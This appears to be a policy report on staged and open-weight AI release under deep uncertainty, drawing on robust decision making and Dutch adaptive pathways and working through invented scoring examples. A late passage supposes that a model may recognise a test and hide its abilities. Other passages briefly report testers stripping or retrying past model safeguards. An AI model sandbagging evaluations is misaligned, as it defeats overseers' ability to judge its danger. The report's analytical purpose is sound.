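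Misuse is harder to measure. Incident databases depend largely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that attracted the most attention rather than the most common or most serious ones. Some developers publish broad statistics about how customers use their hosted models, but nobody can collect complete records from copies running on private computers. An analyst would therefore know least about use under open-weight release, the policy that causes the most concern. Evidence about defences is also thin because many safeguards are too new to have a long record in real use.

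The number of combinations also grows quickly. With ten uncertain inputs, testing just a high and a low value of each takes 1,024 runs per policy, and testing five values of each takes almost 10 million. Analysts usually run a sample of the combinations. One common technique, Latin hypercube sampling, divides each input's range into equal slices and draws one value from every slice, so a few hundred runs can cover the whole range of each input.

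### Proposals and computed results

Researchers have been proposing these methods for AI governance for several years. *Model-Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, based on a 2022 talk by Max Reddel, introduces policy researchers to simulation models that combine social and technical factors. Reddel's *Rebooting AI Governance* proposed applying the approach to AI in 2023. One online commenter on this work wrote that nobody had yet done this, and that earlier models of AI governance came mostly from game theory and standard economics.

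Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) is a project to map the arguments about AI danger. Its long-term plan was to turn the map into a quantitative model that would estimate, for example, the probability of a particular catastrophe. An analyst using robust decision making (RDM) could use the same map without settling on those probabilities, by varying the disputed assumptions and checking which policies fail.

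*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* argues for generating thousands of scenarios, on the grounds that preparing for only the few most likely ones is often futile in such a changeable system. It recommends starting with shared software for the parts of the problem that interest many AI governance groups. This would spread the development cost, but any mistake in the software would affect every group that used it.

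Research papers were discussing the idea by 2026. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that governments should not rely on one forecast of AI progress to 2030, and proposes a framework of risk tiers, conditional controls and regular revision. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites the standard handbook on decisions under deep uncertainty and RAND's guide to RDM. Ziosi and colleagues mention RDM as a possible way to choose between deploying, delaying and restricting a model, but consider its suitability for frontier AI largely untested.

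No published study appears to have tested open, staged and hosted release across many simulated futures and reported where each one fails. The closest computational work is the harm models by Righetti and by Murray and colleagues, which could supply the misuse part of an RDM study but do not compare release policies. The evidence that RDM helps with decisions therefore comes from other fields, mainly water and climate, where analysts started with better models.

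### Errors that every run shares

RDM grew partly out of a dispute at RAND over whether to trust models that cannot predict. In the early 1980s, RAND researchers were building detailed simulations of war. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, a British fleet began a two-month voyage to retake them, and everyone knew which forces each side had. Sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to forecast the result. The modellers declined, saying their simulations offered insight rather than predictions, and the sceptics questioned what use that insight was.

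RDM's founders responded by using models to explore the consequences of different assumptions. This is a reasonable use of an imperfect model, but it doesn't protect against a mistaken assumption that stays the same in every run.

The 100 futures above contain an assumption of this kind, since the competitor's date never depends on what the developer does. Suppose instead that the competitor hears of the trial and publishes two months earlier, or immediately if it was already within two months of publishing. Publishing after six months now fails in 67 futures instead of 55, and waiting for the repairs fails in 64 instead of 45. Waiting is still better, but its advantage shrinks from 10 futures to 3, which more runs of the original model would not have revealed.

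Attackers respond to policy as well. They might save up the flaws they find until many organisations have relaxed their security, or turn to targets that defenders have neglected. Analysts can build such reactions into a model by simulating individual attackers and companies that follow rules and learn from one another. But analysts have to write those rules, and for AI they have little evidence to base them on.

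Sampling causes a different problem, because any count of failures depends on how much weight each future gets. The small model gives equal weight to each competitor date from 1 to 10 months. Over that range, publishing after six months fails in 55% of futures and waiting for the repairs fails in 45%. If the analyst extends the range to 20 months, the failure rates fall to about 48% and 23%. Waiting now appears to fail about half as often as publishing, although nobody has learned anything new about the competitor.

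The choice of sampling scale can also reverse which policy is favoured, even when both scales seem like neutral ways to treat ignorance. With the scores used earlier for expected value, opening now beats staging if the probability of severe harm is below about 1.3%. If an analyst doesn't know this probability and samples it evenly between 0.01% and 10%, opening now is better in about 13% of cases. If the analyst samples the same range evenly on a logarithmic scale, which gives the same weight to each tenfold step, opening now is better in about 71%.

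Practitioners reply that they don't have to treat the counts as probabilities. Lempert illustrates RDM with a study of climate policy that compared a carbon tax alone with a tax plus subsidies for cleaner technology. The study used 1,611 futures and a model with 30 uncertain inputs. Its main result was a chart showing which policy did better for each combination of two probabilities, the chance that markets would be slow to adopt new technology and the chance that climate damage would be high. The tax alone did better only when both were fairly low. Readers could find their own beliefs on the chart and see which policy those beliefs supported. This largely answers the objection for the two probabilities on the chart, but the sample of futures still affects the averages the chart is based on.

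Like the RAND team that studied the next century, the climate researchers rejected futures that conflicted with the historical record, in this case fifty years of economic growth and energy use. Even so, projected emissions for the middle of the century differed by up to a factor of ten among the remaining futures. If projections can vary that much after fifty years of data, the few years of data on powerful AI models will rule out very few futures.

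A third safeguard is to look for counterexamples. The climate researchers had based their conclusion on only six of the 30 inputs, so they had an algorithm search the rest for any plausible future that would overturn it. The algorithm ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none. This is a good test of a conclusion, but it can only vary inputs the model already contains, so it would not have discovered the competitor's reaction in the small example.

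One reply in the discussion of *Model-Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty* defends the approach more modestly, arguing only that it is better than the default. The reply adds that experts could write a few scenarios by hand, as climate researchers do, and let the interested parties help choose among them. Handwritten scenarios may suit a developer with only weeks to decide. Decision-makers often can't afford to build a full simulation, and researchers still don't know when two analyses that frame a problem differently will reach the same answer.

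A developer could also build two or three small models with different assumptions about how the world works. In the example, one model keeps the competitor's date fixed and the other lets the competitor react. Halving the repair time reduces the failures of the six-month policy from 55 to 20 in the first model and from 67 to 40 in the second, so paying for faster repairs is worthwhile in both if the developer can afford it. Waiting until repairs are complete is much harder to justify, because most of its advantage disappears once the competitor reacts.

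## Planning a release in steps

A developer can make the timing of a model's release depend on later events, for example by waiting until defenders have repaired the flaws the model exposes. An adaptive pathway extends this idea to a series of decisions. Planners choose a first action, estimate when it will stop being good enough, and map what could follow it. They can leave most later decisions open, as long as nothing they do in the meantime rules out good options.

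### How an adaptive pathway works

The method comes from Dutch water planning. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combined two earlier approaches. In the first, planners started with a basic plan, identified how it might fail and prepared responses. In the second, they estimated how long each possible action would work and what could replace it.

Planners first define success precisely enough to tell when a policy has failed. They then estimate, year by year, how the current policy and each alternative would perform in many possible futures. An action reaches its tipping point when conditions have changed so much that it no longer meets the objective. The date on which this happens is its sell-by date, which varies between futures. A dike built for half a metre of sea-level rise has the same tipping point in every future, but its sell-by date might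 be 2060 if the sea rises quickly and 2110 if it rises slowly. Planners only need a rough estimate, such as that an action will probably last about 50 years, within a range of 40 to 60.

The planners then draw a diagram like a metro map, with time running from left to right. Each action is a line that ends at a terminal when the action no longer meets the minimum standard, and transfer stations mark where planners can switch to another action. Every complete route meets that standard, so people can choose between routes by comparing costs and side effects.

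In an illustration by Haasnoot and colleagues, the current policy starts missing its targets after four years, and planners can replace it with action A, B, C or D. A and D work for the rest of the century in every future. C does too, unless one particular scenario comes true, in which case the planners have to switch again. B works for only about five years, but it may be the best first step if it is cheap and five years are long enough to learn whether C would last.

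*Exploring pathways for sustainable water management in river deltas* (Haasnoot, Middelkoop and colleagues, 2012) used such maps to look for dead ends as well as good routes. The 2013 method adds a monitoring system, with signposts to watch and triggers that start the next action. The finished plan separates what the planners must do now from what they can postpone, and includes any early work needed to keep a later route open.

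### The Rhine Delta map

Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a large lake behind a dam that supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry periods. They defined success as a hundred years with no floods, no damage to nature, and water shortages no more than about once in ten years. By 2100 the sea could rise by 35 to 85 centimetres, and summer rainfall could increase slightly or fall by 19%. The Dutch population, then 16 million, could shrink to 12 million or grow to 24 million.

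The team had no model fast enough to simulate every action over time, so it estimated the sell-by dates from expert judgement and earlier studies. The main options for water supply were as follows.

| Action | Works until about | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the lake by 0.1 m in spring | 2050–2060 | Little or none |
| Use water more efficiently in the surrounding regions | 2050–2070 | Low |
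| Let the lake fall by 0.6 m in dry periods | 2060–2070 | Low |
| Raise the lake by 0.6 m in spring | 2070–2090 | Low |
| Raise the lake by 1.1 m in spring | After 2100 | Moderate |
| Grow crops that tolerate drought or salt | After 2100 | Moderate |
| Turn farmland over to nature or towns | After 2100 | Low |

The current plan would last about 30 years, and small improvements would add roughly ten more. After that, the planners would have to switch to another plan. The team removed routes that began with one of the largest actions, because the country might never need it and could still take it later. It also removed routes that switched to new crops or land uses after the government had paid to raise the lake's water level much higher.

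Some choices elsewhere in the water system would rule out options on this map. To prevent floods, the government could let the lake rise with the sea, so that excess water still drains out by gravity, or hold the lake at its present level and install large pumps. Choosing the pumps would rule out storing more water by raising the lake.

The team then drew preferred routes for three kinds of people. Those who trust government control would manage the lake's level, those who care most about nature and fairness would change crops or move farms, and those who trust markets would rely on efficiency and new crop varieties. The routes overlapped at the start and separated at three decision points. All three groups could accept more efficient water use as a first step, though they disagreed about what should follow.

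The resulting plan was modest for the near term. The government would use water more efficiently and let the lake's level vary more. It would not need to raise the lake substantially before 2080. But it would restrict building outside the dikes immediately, because ordinary houses there would make a higher lake much harder to accept. It would also fund research into hardier crops and adapt sluices and dams for a different lake level when they needed maintenance anyway.

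The dates were far from exact. Newer model results showed that the map corresponded to a stricter standard, which allowed a shortage only once in a hundred years. Under the original standard, the current plan might last about 50 years instead of 30. The recommended first steps cost little, so acting on the wrong date would have wasted little, which is a strength of the method. It would matter more if a plan failed sooner than the map showed, because most actions take years to put in place, and planners who wait until the sell-by date to begin are too late.

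### A pathway for one model

A developer can draw a similar map for a single model. It must first define success, for example as keeping attackers from downloading the model before defenders have repaired the flaws the model can find. Haasnoot and colleagues warn that policymakers sometimes keep their targets vague, which makes it hard to tell whether an action has failed. A developer that promises only to release "responsibly" has the same problem.

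| Step | Purpose | What it teaches | What ends it | What it closes off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted testing | Find dangers and give defenders a head start | What the model can do with its safeguards removed | Urgent repairs are complete, or a finding stops the release | Nothing, unless someone steals the weights |
| Hosted access | Bring the benefits to ordinary users | What people try to do, and whether safeguards hold | Misuse stays tolerable, or hosting no longer serves its purpose | The defenders' head start |
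| Wider access, with hosted fine-tuning | Let users adapt the model under supervision | What modified versions can do | Modified versions prove safe enough, or too dangerous | Little, while the weights stay on the developer's servers |
| Public weights | Let anyone run, study and change the model | Only what outsiders report | Nothing the developer can do | Every earlier step, for this model |

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in July 2026, proposes similar steps. Defenders would get the model first so they could repair their systems. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune it to build tools that detect attacks. Vetted safety researchers would study its internal workings. The public would get monitored access before the company considered publishing the weights.

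Hosted fine-tuning is the most useful addition to the debate between open and closed models. Users can train the model on their own data while the company keeps the weights, monitors use and can revoke access. Thinking Machines sells such a service, called Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to recommend this step. It concedes, however, that fine-tuning lets a malicious user get more out of a model than ordinary hosted access does.

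At each step of the proposal, the company would choose the most open option the evidence supports, which need not lead to open weights. A model it holds back today might become safe to publish once defences improve. But criminals who want to avoid exposure may wait for the weights, so a year of monitored, hosted use with little detected misuse is weak evidence of what they would do after the weights are released.

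Tests on deliberately modified versions are better evidence about the last step. Before releasing its Inkling models, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests, then measured their abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The modified versions did about as well as existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release, on topics from self-harm to sabotage. The company concluded that publishing the models was unlikely to add material risk.

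The smaller model went through a brief staged release. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported in mid-July that the company was previewing Inkling-Small and would publish its weights after testing. The company had published them by the end of the month. Neither model was near the frontier, so this was an easy case. It shows that a company can follow the steps when the tests find nothing alarming, but not whether the same company would stop if they found a problem.

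### GLM-5.3 and the two-week trial

Z.ai faced a harder case in August 2026. Axios reported that the company had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai therefore made one of its most important release decisions, whether to teach the model this skill, before it had a finished model to test.

On 14 August, Z.ai announced its two-week delay, with early access for selected partners. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quoted Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds. Wagner took the delay as a sign that Chinese developers were managing these risks in more sophisticated ways. Concordia later published its framework jointly with Z.ai, so it is not a fully independent observer.

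Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training stays with a downloaded copy, and fine-tuning can remove it.

Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. This work was useful, but it makes users safer only once someone fixes the flaws and users install the fixes. If the maintainers had first heard of the flaws on the day of the announcement, they would have had to fix about 174 a day to finish before the weights came out.

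Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. The two American companies' release pathways end at vetted access, a step that Z.ai completed in a fortnight.

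In Anthropic's report of 29 September, Fasano and colleagues described how easily they had got past GLM-5.3's safeguards. By then, Z.ai could no longer strengthen the copies people had downloaded. The US testing centre CAISI had already found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. An October article by Newsroom America describes how the argument between supporters and critics of open models resumed after the report. Z.ai does not appear to have replied publicly.

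The clearest lesson is about timing. If outside testers had tried the same simple attacks during the two-week trial, Z.ai could have trained the model to resist them before publishing it. That would mainly have hindered unskilled attackers, since skilled ones could still have removed the safeguards by fine-tuning. The short trial may also have done little damage, since nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model by early October.

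This was probably not a staged release in the full sense. Z.ai announced the length of the delay at the start and is not known to have said what finding would have made it keep the weights private.

### Green, yellow and red zones

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published after the release gives a general rule for such decisions. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others have modified to be harmful. The developer can publish the weights.
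- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with protective measures. The developer should restrict access or open it in stages.
- **Red:** the model crosses a line for a danger such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. The developer should suspend the release and reassess.

The zone depends on the model's abilities, who could use them, where people would run the model, and how well society could withstand the harm. An unchanged model can therefore move from yellow to green if hospitals fix their software or companies that make DNA screen their orders better. Hosted access provides time to make the later step safer, as well as a chance to test the model.

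A model can also move the other way if, for example, someone publishes a cheaper way of removing safeguards or connects an old model to new tools that make it far more capable. If a published model turns red, Tse and colleagues can only recommend how everyone else should respond. This is also why they want developers to treat a given ability as dangerous at a lower level in an open-weight model than in a hosted one. Filters and account bans reduce some of the risk from hosted models, while a single open release reaches every kind of attacker at once. A skilled team can also strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and share the result with people who could not have done it themselves.

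The zones are less useful for deciding when to move from one step to the next. Developers are supposed to weigh the four factors in a "holistic judgment", with no formula or number separating yellow from green. Two careful assessors could easily put GLM-5.3 in different zones. The framework presents GLM-5.3's release as a practical example of staged access and does not mention Anthropic's findings about the model's safeguards. Thinking Machines acknowledges a similar gap in its own proposal. It has not yet settled what evidence would justify moving to the next step, what would make it pause, or how to measure whether society is ready.

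### Where the comparison with dikes fails

Water planners usually start with small actions and take larger ones only when conditions force them to. A government that has raised a lake by ten centimetres, for example, can later raise it further or lower it again. In a release pathway, the steps leave the developer with less and less control over the model, and a developer who takes the last step cannot go back to an earlier one.

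After a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can still defend against misuse. Software companies can repair flaws faster, websites that host model files can check who downloads them, and governments can prepare for attacks. But these defences take time to set up, and an attacker can start on the day the weights appear. If hospitals need six months to install a set of repairs, they have to start six months before publication for the repairs to do much good.

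Dutch planners face irreversible changes too, such as houses built where a higher lake would flood them, but they can prevent such construction with a building rule. A developer cannot stop a rival from publishing an equivalent model, although a government might have some power to do so.

Public opinion can also close a route. Haasnoot and colleagues (2012) describe how a series of disasters, including a factory fire in 1986 that killed fish for 100 kilometres around, moved Dutch water management from controlling nature towards protecting it. They note that a period without disasters can weaken support for precautions. A year without incidents after GLM-5.3 could similarly make it harder to defend a slow trial for the next model, even if that model were much more dangerous.

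The timescales also differ. An IJsselmeer planner who misjudges a date by ten years may still have decades to adjust. Thinking Machines points out that AI improves so quickly that each stage has to be short, or what defenders learn from it will be out of date.

### What waiting costs

In the invented example, if the trial lasts six months and the chance of severe harm is 2%, staging is worth about 6.6 points more than opening the weights now. If the benefits of openness are lost at a steady rate, each additional month of trial lowers the value of staging by about 2 points. The example assumes six months are enough to reveal the danger, so extending the trial has no benefit, and a trial longer than about nine months is worse than opening the weights at the start.

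A long trial can become pointless before it ends if a rival releases the weights of a comparable model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, so the defenders in Project Glasswing had a head start of between four and five months. That is at the short end of the UK AI Security Institute's finding that open-weight models trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months. A frontier developer that plans a year of hosted access should expect attackers to have access to a comparable model for much of that year.

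An adaptive plan can allow for this. In the earlier set of 100 futures, a developer that waits for the repairs, whatever the competitor does, fails 45 times and publishes after 5.5 months on average. If it instead publishes as soon as either the repairs are complete or the competitor publishes, it still fails in the same 45 futures, because in each of them the competitor has already released the dangerous ability. But it publishes after 3.85 months on average, so people get the benefits sooner.

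This rule works only if the competitor's model is equivalent for the danger in question and a second copy adds no harm. It also lets the least careful developer set the timetable for everyone who adopts it. If five companies each promise to wait for repairs unless somebody else publishes first, one early release by any of them frees the other four to follow. A government that could persuade all five to wait would prevent failures that no single company's pathway can.

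### Actions worth taking in every future

Water planners look for "no-regret" actions, which are worth taking whatever happens. More efficient water use around the IJsselmeer comes close, and some work on AI models may too.

One candidate is filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data. Tse and colleagues report that models trained on filtered data resist harmful fine-tuning much better than models with safeguards added later, and perform just as well on unrelated tasks. Like the Dutch building rule, filtering has to happen early to keep a later option open. If a developer considers publishing a model only after training it on unfiltered data, it is too late to use the most durable safeguard.

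An attacker can get around filtering by supplying the missing information in a prompt, and a sufficiently capable model might infer it. Thinking Machines expects filtering to suit biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific laboratory findings. Filtering is likely to be harder for hacking, which uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming. It would also make the model less helpful to legitimate virologists, so even this action has a downside in the small-harm future.

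*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) makes the most ambitious case for early action by governments. It recommends that they avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. It argues that a government needs years to hire experts, set up secure ways of receiving information and learn how to test models, so one that starts only once the danger is obvious will probably be too late to respond proportionately.

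They recommend reporting requirements for developers, protection for whistleblowers, information sharing between allied governments, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They also want governments to build their own capacity to test models before release, and to set voluntary security standards that help prevent the theft of model weights. Several of these measures would directly improve a release pathway. For example, a public laboratory could do the vetted testing, so that developers would not be the only judges of their own results.

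Winter and Bullock say that all this would impose only "negligible burdens" on AI companies, with taxpayers bearing the cost. Optimists and pessimists about AI should therefore both support it, whatever they would later do with the new capacity. LawAI, the institute where both work, announced the essay in *Radical Optionality* (2026), which accepts that some safety measures hold back innovation and makes the claim only for a particular class of policies.

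Even within that class, the burdens may become significant. Reports take staff time, and a mandatory test can delay a release. A government office that collects details of dangerous abilities becomes a target for spies, and officials could misuse their new powers. Future of Life Institute's *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, an interview with Bullock, covers the worry that the strategy is convenient for industry and the risk of concentrating power in companies or government.

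Winter and Bullock also argue that the stakes are so high that almost anything governments can do to improve the odds, even marginally, would justify its cost. This argument is too permissive to guide a budget, because it equally supports funding a testing laboratory and repairing hospital software, and a government can't spend the same money on both.

The invented example shows that a "no regret" measure can still lose in some futures. Suppose a developer has decided to stage its release, but its own trial would miss the danger half the time. A public laboratory that always catches the danger loses 2 points in every future, including the two milder ones where it brings no benefit, and saves 470 if harm is severe. On average it is worth building only if the probability of severe harm is above about 0.4%, so someone who puts that probability at 0.1% could reasonably object.

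A developer or government using minimax regret would build the laboratory anyway, since the largest regret is 2 points with it and 468 without it. But this result depends on keeping the losses from the laboratory small. If its tests add a month to the trial, the loss in the milder futures roughly doubles, and the probability at which the laboratory becomes worthwhile rises to about 0.9%.

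## Choosing signposts and setting triggers

A developer that releases a model in steps has to decide what would justify taking the next step or stopping. Planners do this with signposts, the quantities they monitor, and triggers, the values at which they take an action they have already agreed on. "We will pause if misuse gets worse" contains neither, because it doesn't specify how to measure misuse or how much would be too much. A usable version might be "We will keep the weights private if outside testers can get the model to break into a simulated company network more than once in ten attempts."

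### What makes a signpost usable

A good signpost is tied to the way the plan would fail and changes early enough for someone to respond. Different testers can measure it and get roughly the same result, and people who would gain from a particular result can't easily produce it without changing the underlying danger.

The Californian water agency's reserve, the gap between available water and demand, did well on all four. The agency could calculate it from its own records, the reserve would normally shrink before customers ran short, and nobody had much to gain by faking it. No single quantity is as convenient for release decisions.

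| Candidate | Measurable? | Tied to failure? | Early? | Hard to game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Yes for hacking, less so for biology | Partly | Yes, on closed models | Not if the developer does the testing |
| Lag of open models behind closed ones | Yes, but measures differ | Only alongside a capability test | Yes | Partly |
| Observed misuse | Poorly, once weights are public | Closely | No | No, attackers hide |
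| Durability of safeguards | Yes, as the cost of removing them | Partly | Yes | Fairly |
| Readiness of defences | Partly | Closely | Yes | No, it is easy to overstate |

Observed misuse is the signpost closest to the harm, but once the weights are public, the developer can't respond to it by withdrawing the model. Counts of misuse are also incomplete, though *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* suggests that media reports can serve as an early warning. Misuse observed during the hosted stage is a more useful signpost, because the developer can see some of it and still change the release plan.

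Safeguard durability is easy to measure but has hardly changed. NTIA cited a 2023 result in which researchers removed the safety training from a small version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Three years later, safeguards barely slowed the British government's testers. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a hacking task, they tried again until it complied. A signpost that always indicates weak safeguards can't help anyone decide when to tighten a policy, though it could help them decide when to loosen one. A developer might agree to publish sooner if outside experts cannot strip the safeguards for less than, say, $1 million.

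The readiness of defences is closely tied to failure, but a developer could easily measure it the wrong way. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received the updates. A developer that counted finished fixes would have recorded those flaws as closed just when attackers could learn about them. The share of users who have installed a fix is a better signpost, though it is harder to measure.

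None of the five candidates measures what the public loses while weights stay private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) offers some evidence. In its survey, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones. It also reports that eight of the ten most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosted models, had open weights. But OpenRouter's customers use hosted copies, so this figure shows that open-weight models are popular, not how many people need the weights themselves.

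### The lag between open and closed models

The lag is useful because closed models preview what open ones will soon be able to do. To measure it, testers find the closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and count the months between their release dates. The UK AI Security Institute did this in its July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, giving each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. The hardest were meant for people with at least ten years' experience. The institute also used longer exercises in which a model had to work its way through a simulated network.

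Other organisations use broader measures. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general capability. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* describes CAISI's own overall measure. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, uses data from the evaluator METR on the length of software tasks a model can complete.

| Measurement | What it compares | Lag in months |
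|---|---|---:|
| UK AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | General capability | About 6 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4, reported by Digital Watch | General capability | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |
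| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of software tasks | 4.4 |

These figures are closer together than the estimates NTIA received in 2024, which ranged from about six months to a year and a half. Meta told the agency then that nobody could give a general estimate. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, warned that the lag depended on funding that a few rich backers could withdraw.

The lag depends on the measure. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the British hacking tasks and about eight months behind on CAISI's overall measure. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview, a model from about four months earlier, at building exploits, but it is six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's hacking index. It is also unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking, since the British hacking figures fell while Epoch AI's general average rose slightly. A developer worried about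 one danger should use the lag for that danger and plan for the short end of the range.

The British figure may be slightly too long, because the testers did not try to get the best performance from the open models. Measuring from release dates can make the lag look too short. If a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open model matches it in August, the measured lag is four months, although the company's model had the ability seven months before the open one.

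Mozilla's estimates also show how quickly a lag might change. Closed models can handle tasks an estimated 1.74 times as long as open models can, and the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, which gives the 4.4-month lag. The task length for open models doubles every 3.9 months, so they would catch up in about 11 months if both trends continued. Such trends seldom continue so steadily, but a government planning nine months of preparation shouldn't assume that today's lag will last until it finishes.

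### When the warning comes too late

NTIA's *Recommendations*, a chapter of the agency's 2024 report, uses the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a closed model gaining an ability and open ones matching it. Whether the runway is long enough depends on the lead time, which is the time it takes to notice a change, decide on a response and put it in place.

Suppose a government starts preparing hospitals and water companies when the first closed model crosses a danger line, and the preparation takes nine months, which is an assumption because nobody has measured it. The defences would be two months late if open models cross the same line seven months after the closed model, and five months late if they cross it after four.

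Testing and decision-making take time too. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model's release. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* recommends reviewing controls on a fixed cycle, such as every three or six months. A government that reviewed the evidence only twice a year would wait three months on average before acting on new results. With a four-month lag, all the time available to act could pass before the review.

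Testing closed models before their release would recover some of this time. According to Gizmodo, a US executive order of June 2026 calls for a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access up to 30 days before a wider release. The limit was reportedly 90 days in an earlier draft. If testers found the danger immediately, 30 days of access would shorten the delay from between two and five months to between about one and four. With 90 days, the result would come between one month early and two months late.

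A government could instead set the trigger below the danger line. Suppose the line is a hacking task that takes an expert 20 hours, and abilities grow at Mozilla's rate for closed models. The government would gain two months by acting when closed models can do 16-hour tasks, and five months by acting when they can do 11-hour tasks. METR's data cover software work in general, so the rate for hacking could differ.

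Such a rule can also fail when progress is abrupt. UK AISI says that in April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. A model that jumped from 10-hour tasks to 25-hour ones would pass the early trigger and the danger line on the same day.

An earlier trigger also produces more false alarms. Suppose a government tracks 12 dangerous abilities, of which five eventually reach the danger line and seven stall halfway. A trigger at the line starts five preparations, all of them late. A trigger at the halfway point starts 12, of which seven turn out to be unnecessary. If a timely preparation prevents 50 points of harm, a late one prevents 15, and each imposes a burden of 10, the early trigger is worth 130 points and the late one 25. The early trigger remains better until the burden of each preparation exceeds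 25 points. A ban on publishing weights could exceed that, but repairing hospital software is unlikely to, because the repairs are useful anyway.

### How many dangerous models a trial can miss

So far, the invented example's score of −60 for staging in the severe-harm future has stood for a trial that always catches the danger but costs something to run. It can also stand for a trial that costs no more than hosting but sometimes fails. If the trial catches the danger, the model stays hosted and the score is −20. If it misses, the developer publishes and the score is −1000. With a miss rate *m*, the average is:

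V(staged, severe harm) = −20 − 980*m*

A score of −60 therefore corresponds to a trial that misses about 4% of dangerous models. Staging's regret in this future is 980*m*, where *m* is the miss rate, and the largest regret for hosted access is 60. Minimax regret therefore switches from staging to hosted access once the miss rate exceeds about 6%. If the trial also lowers staging's score by the 40 points assumed earlier, the switch happens at about 2%.

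Developers can reduce misses by making the trigger stricter, but they will hold back more safe models. In the example, a safe model that stays hosted scores 40 instead of 80 in the small-harm future, and −10 instead of 15 if a competitor openly releases an equivalent model. The next table compares three invented triggers. As before, *p* is the probability of severe harm.

| Trigger | Dangerous models missed | Safe models held back | Largest regret | Expected value, *p* = 2% | Expected value, *p* = 10% |
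|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict | 2% | 30% | 32 | 36.2 | 30.0 |
| Medium | 4% | 10% | 39 | 42.2 | 33.9 |
| Loose | 8% | 3% | 78 | 43.6 | 32.0 |

The strict trigger is best by minimax regret. The loose trigger has the highest expected value if *p* is 2%, and the medium trigger does if *p* is 10%. At 2%, the strict trigger has a lower expected value than opening the weights immediately (38.8 points), because it withholds so many harmless models from the public.

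The disagreement comes from how each method weighs false alarms. A staged release that always ends in refusal is the same as hosted access, so false alarms alone cannot raise staging's largest regret above 60. One extra percentage point of false alarms lowers expected value more than one extra point of misses when *p* is below about 3.2%. People who agree to stage a release may therefore still disagree about the trigger, for the same reason they disagreed about opening the weights.

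### Whether tests can be that reliable

Some misses are due to chance and can be prevented with little effort by repeating the test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the Chinese model was significantly less capable than the most recent closed models. Yet TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts. UK AISI estimates that this exercise would take a human expert about 20 hours.

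Suppose a model succeeds one time in ten, and the developer treats any success as dangerous. The developer would miss the danger 35% of the time with ten attempts, and would need 31 attempts to reduce this below 4%. At the $46 per attempt that UK AISI estimated for GLM-5.2, 31 attempts would cost less than $1,500, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a model.

More attempts do not correct errors that affect every attempt. The testers may use poor prompts, set too small a computing budget or mistake a refusal for inability. A model may also recognise the test and hide what it can do. If one dangerous model in 20 hid its abilities this way, the trial would miss at least 5% of dangerous models however often the testers repeated it. If the trial also missed 4% of the rest, it would miss almost 9% in total, and a developer using minimax regret should choose hosted access.

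Tests can also exaggerate danger. The British simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-protected company. A developer that had used the virology troubleshooting test as its trigger might have held back a model that would have given novices little help, judging by the later laboratory trial.

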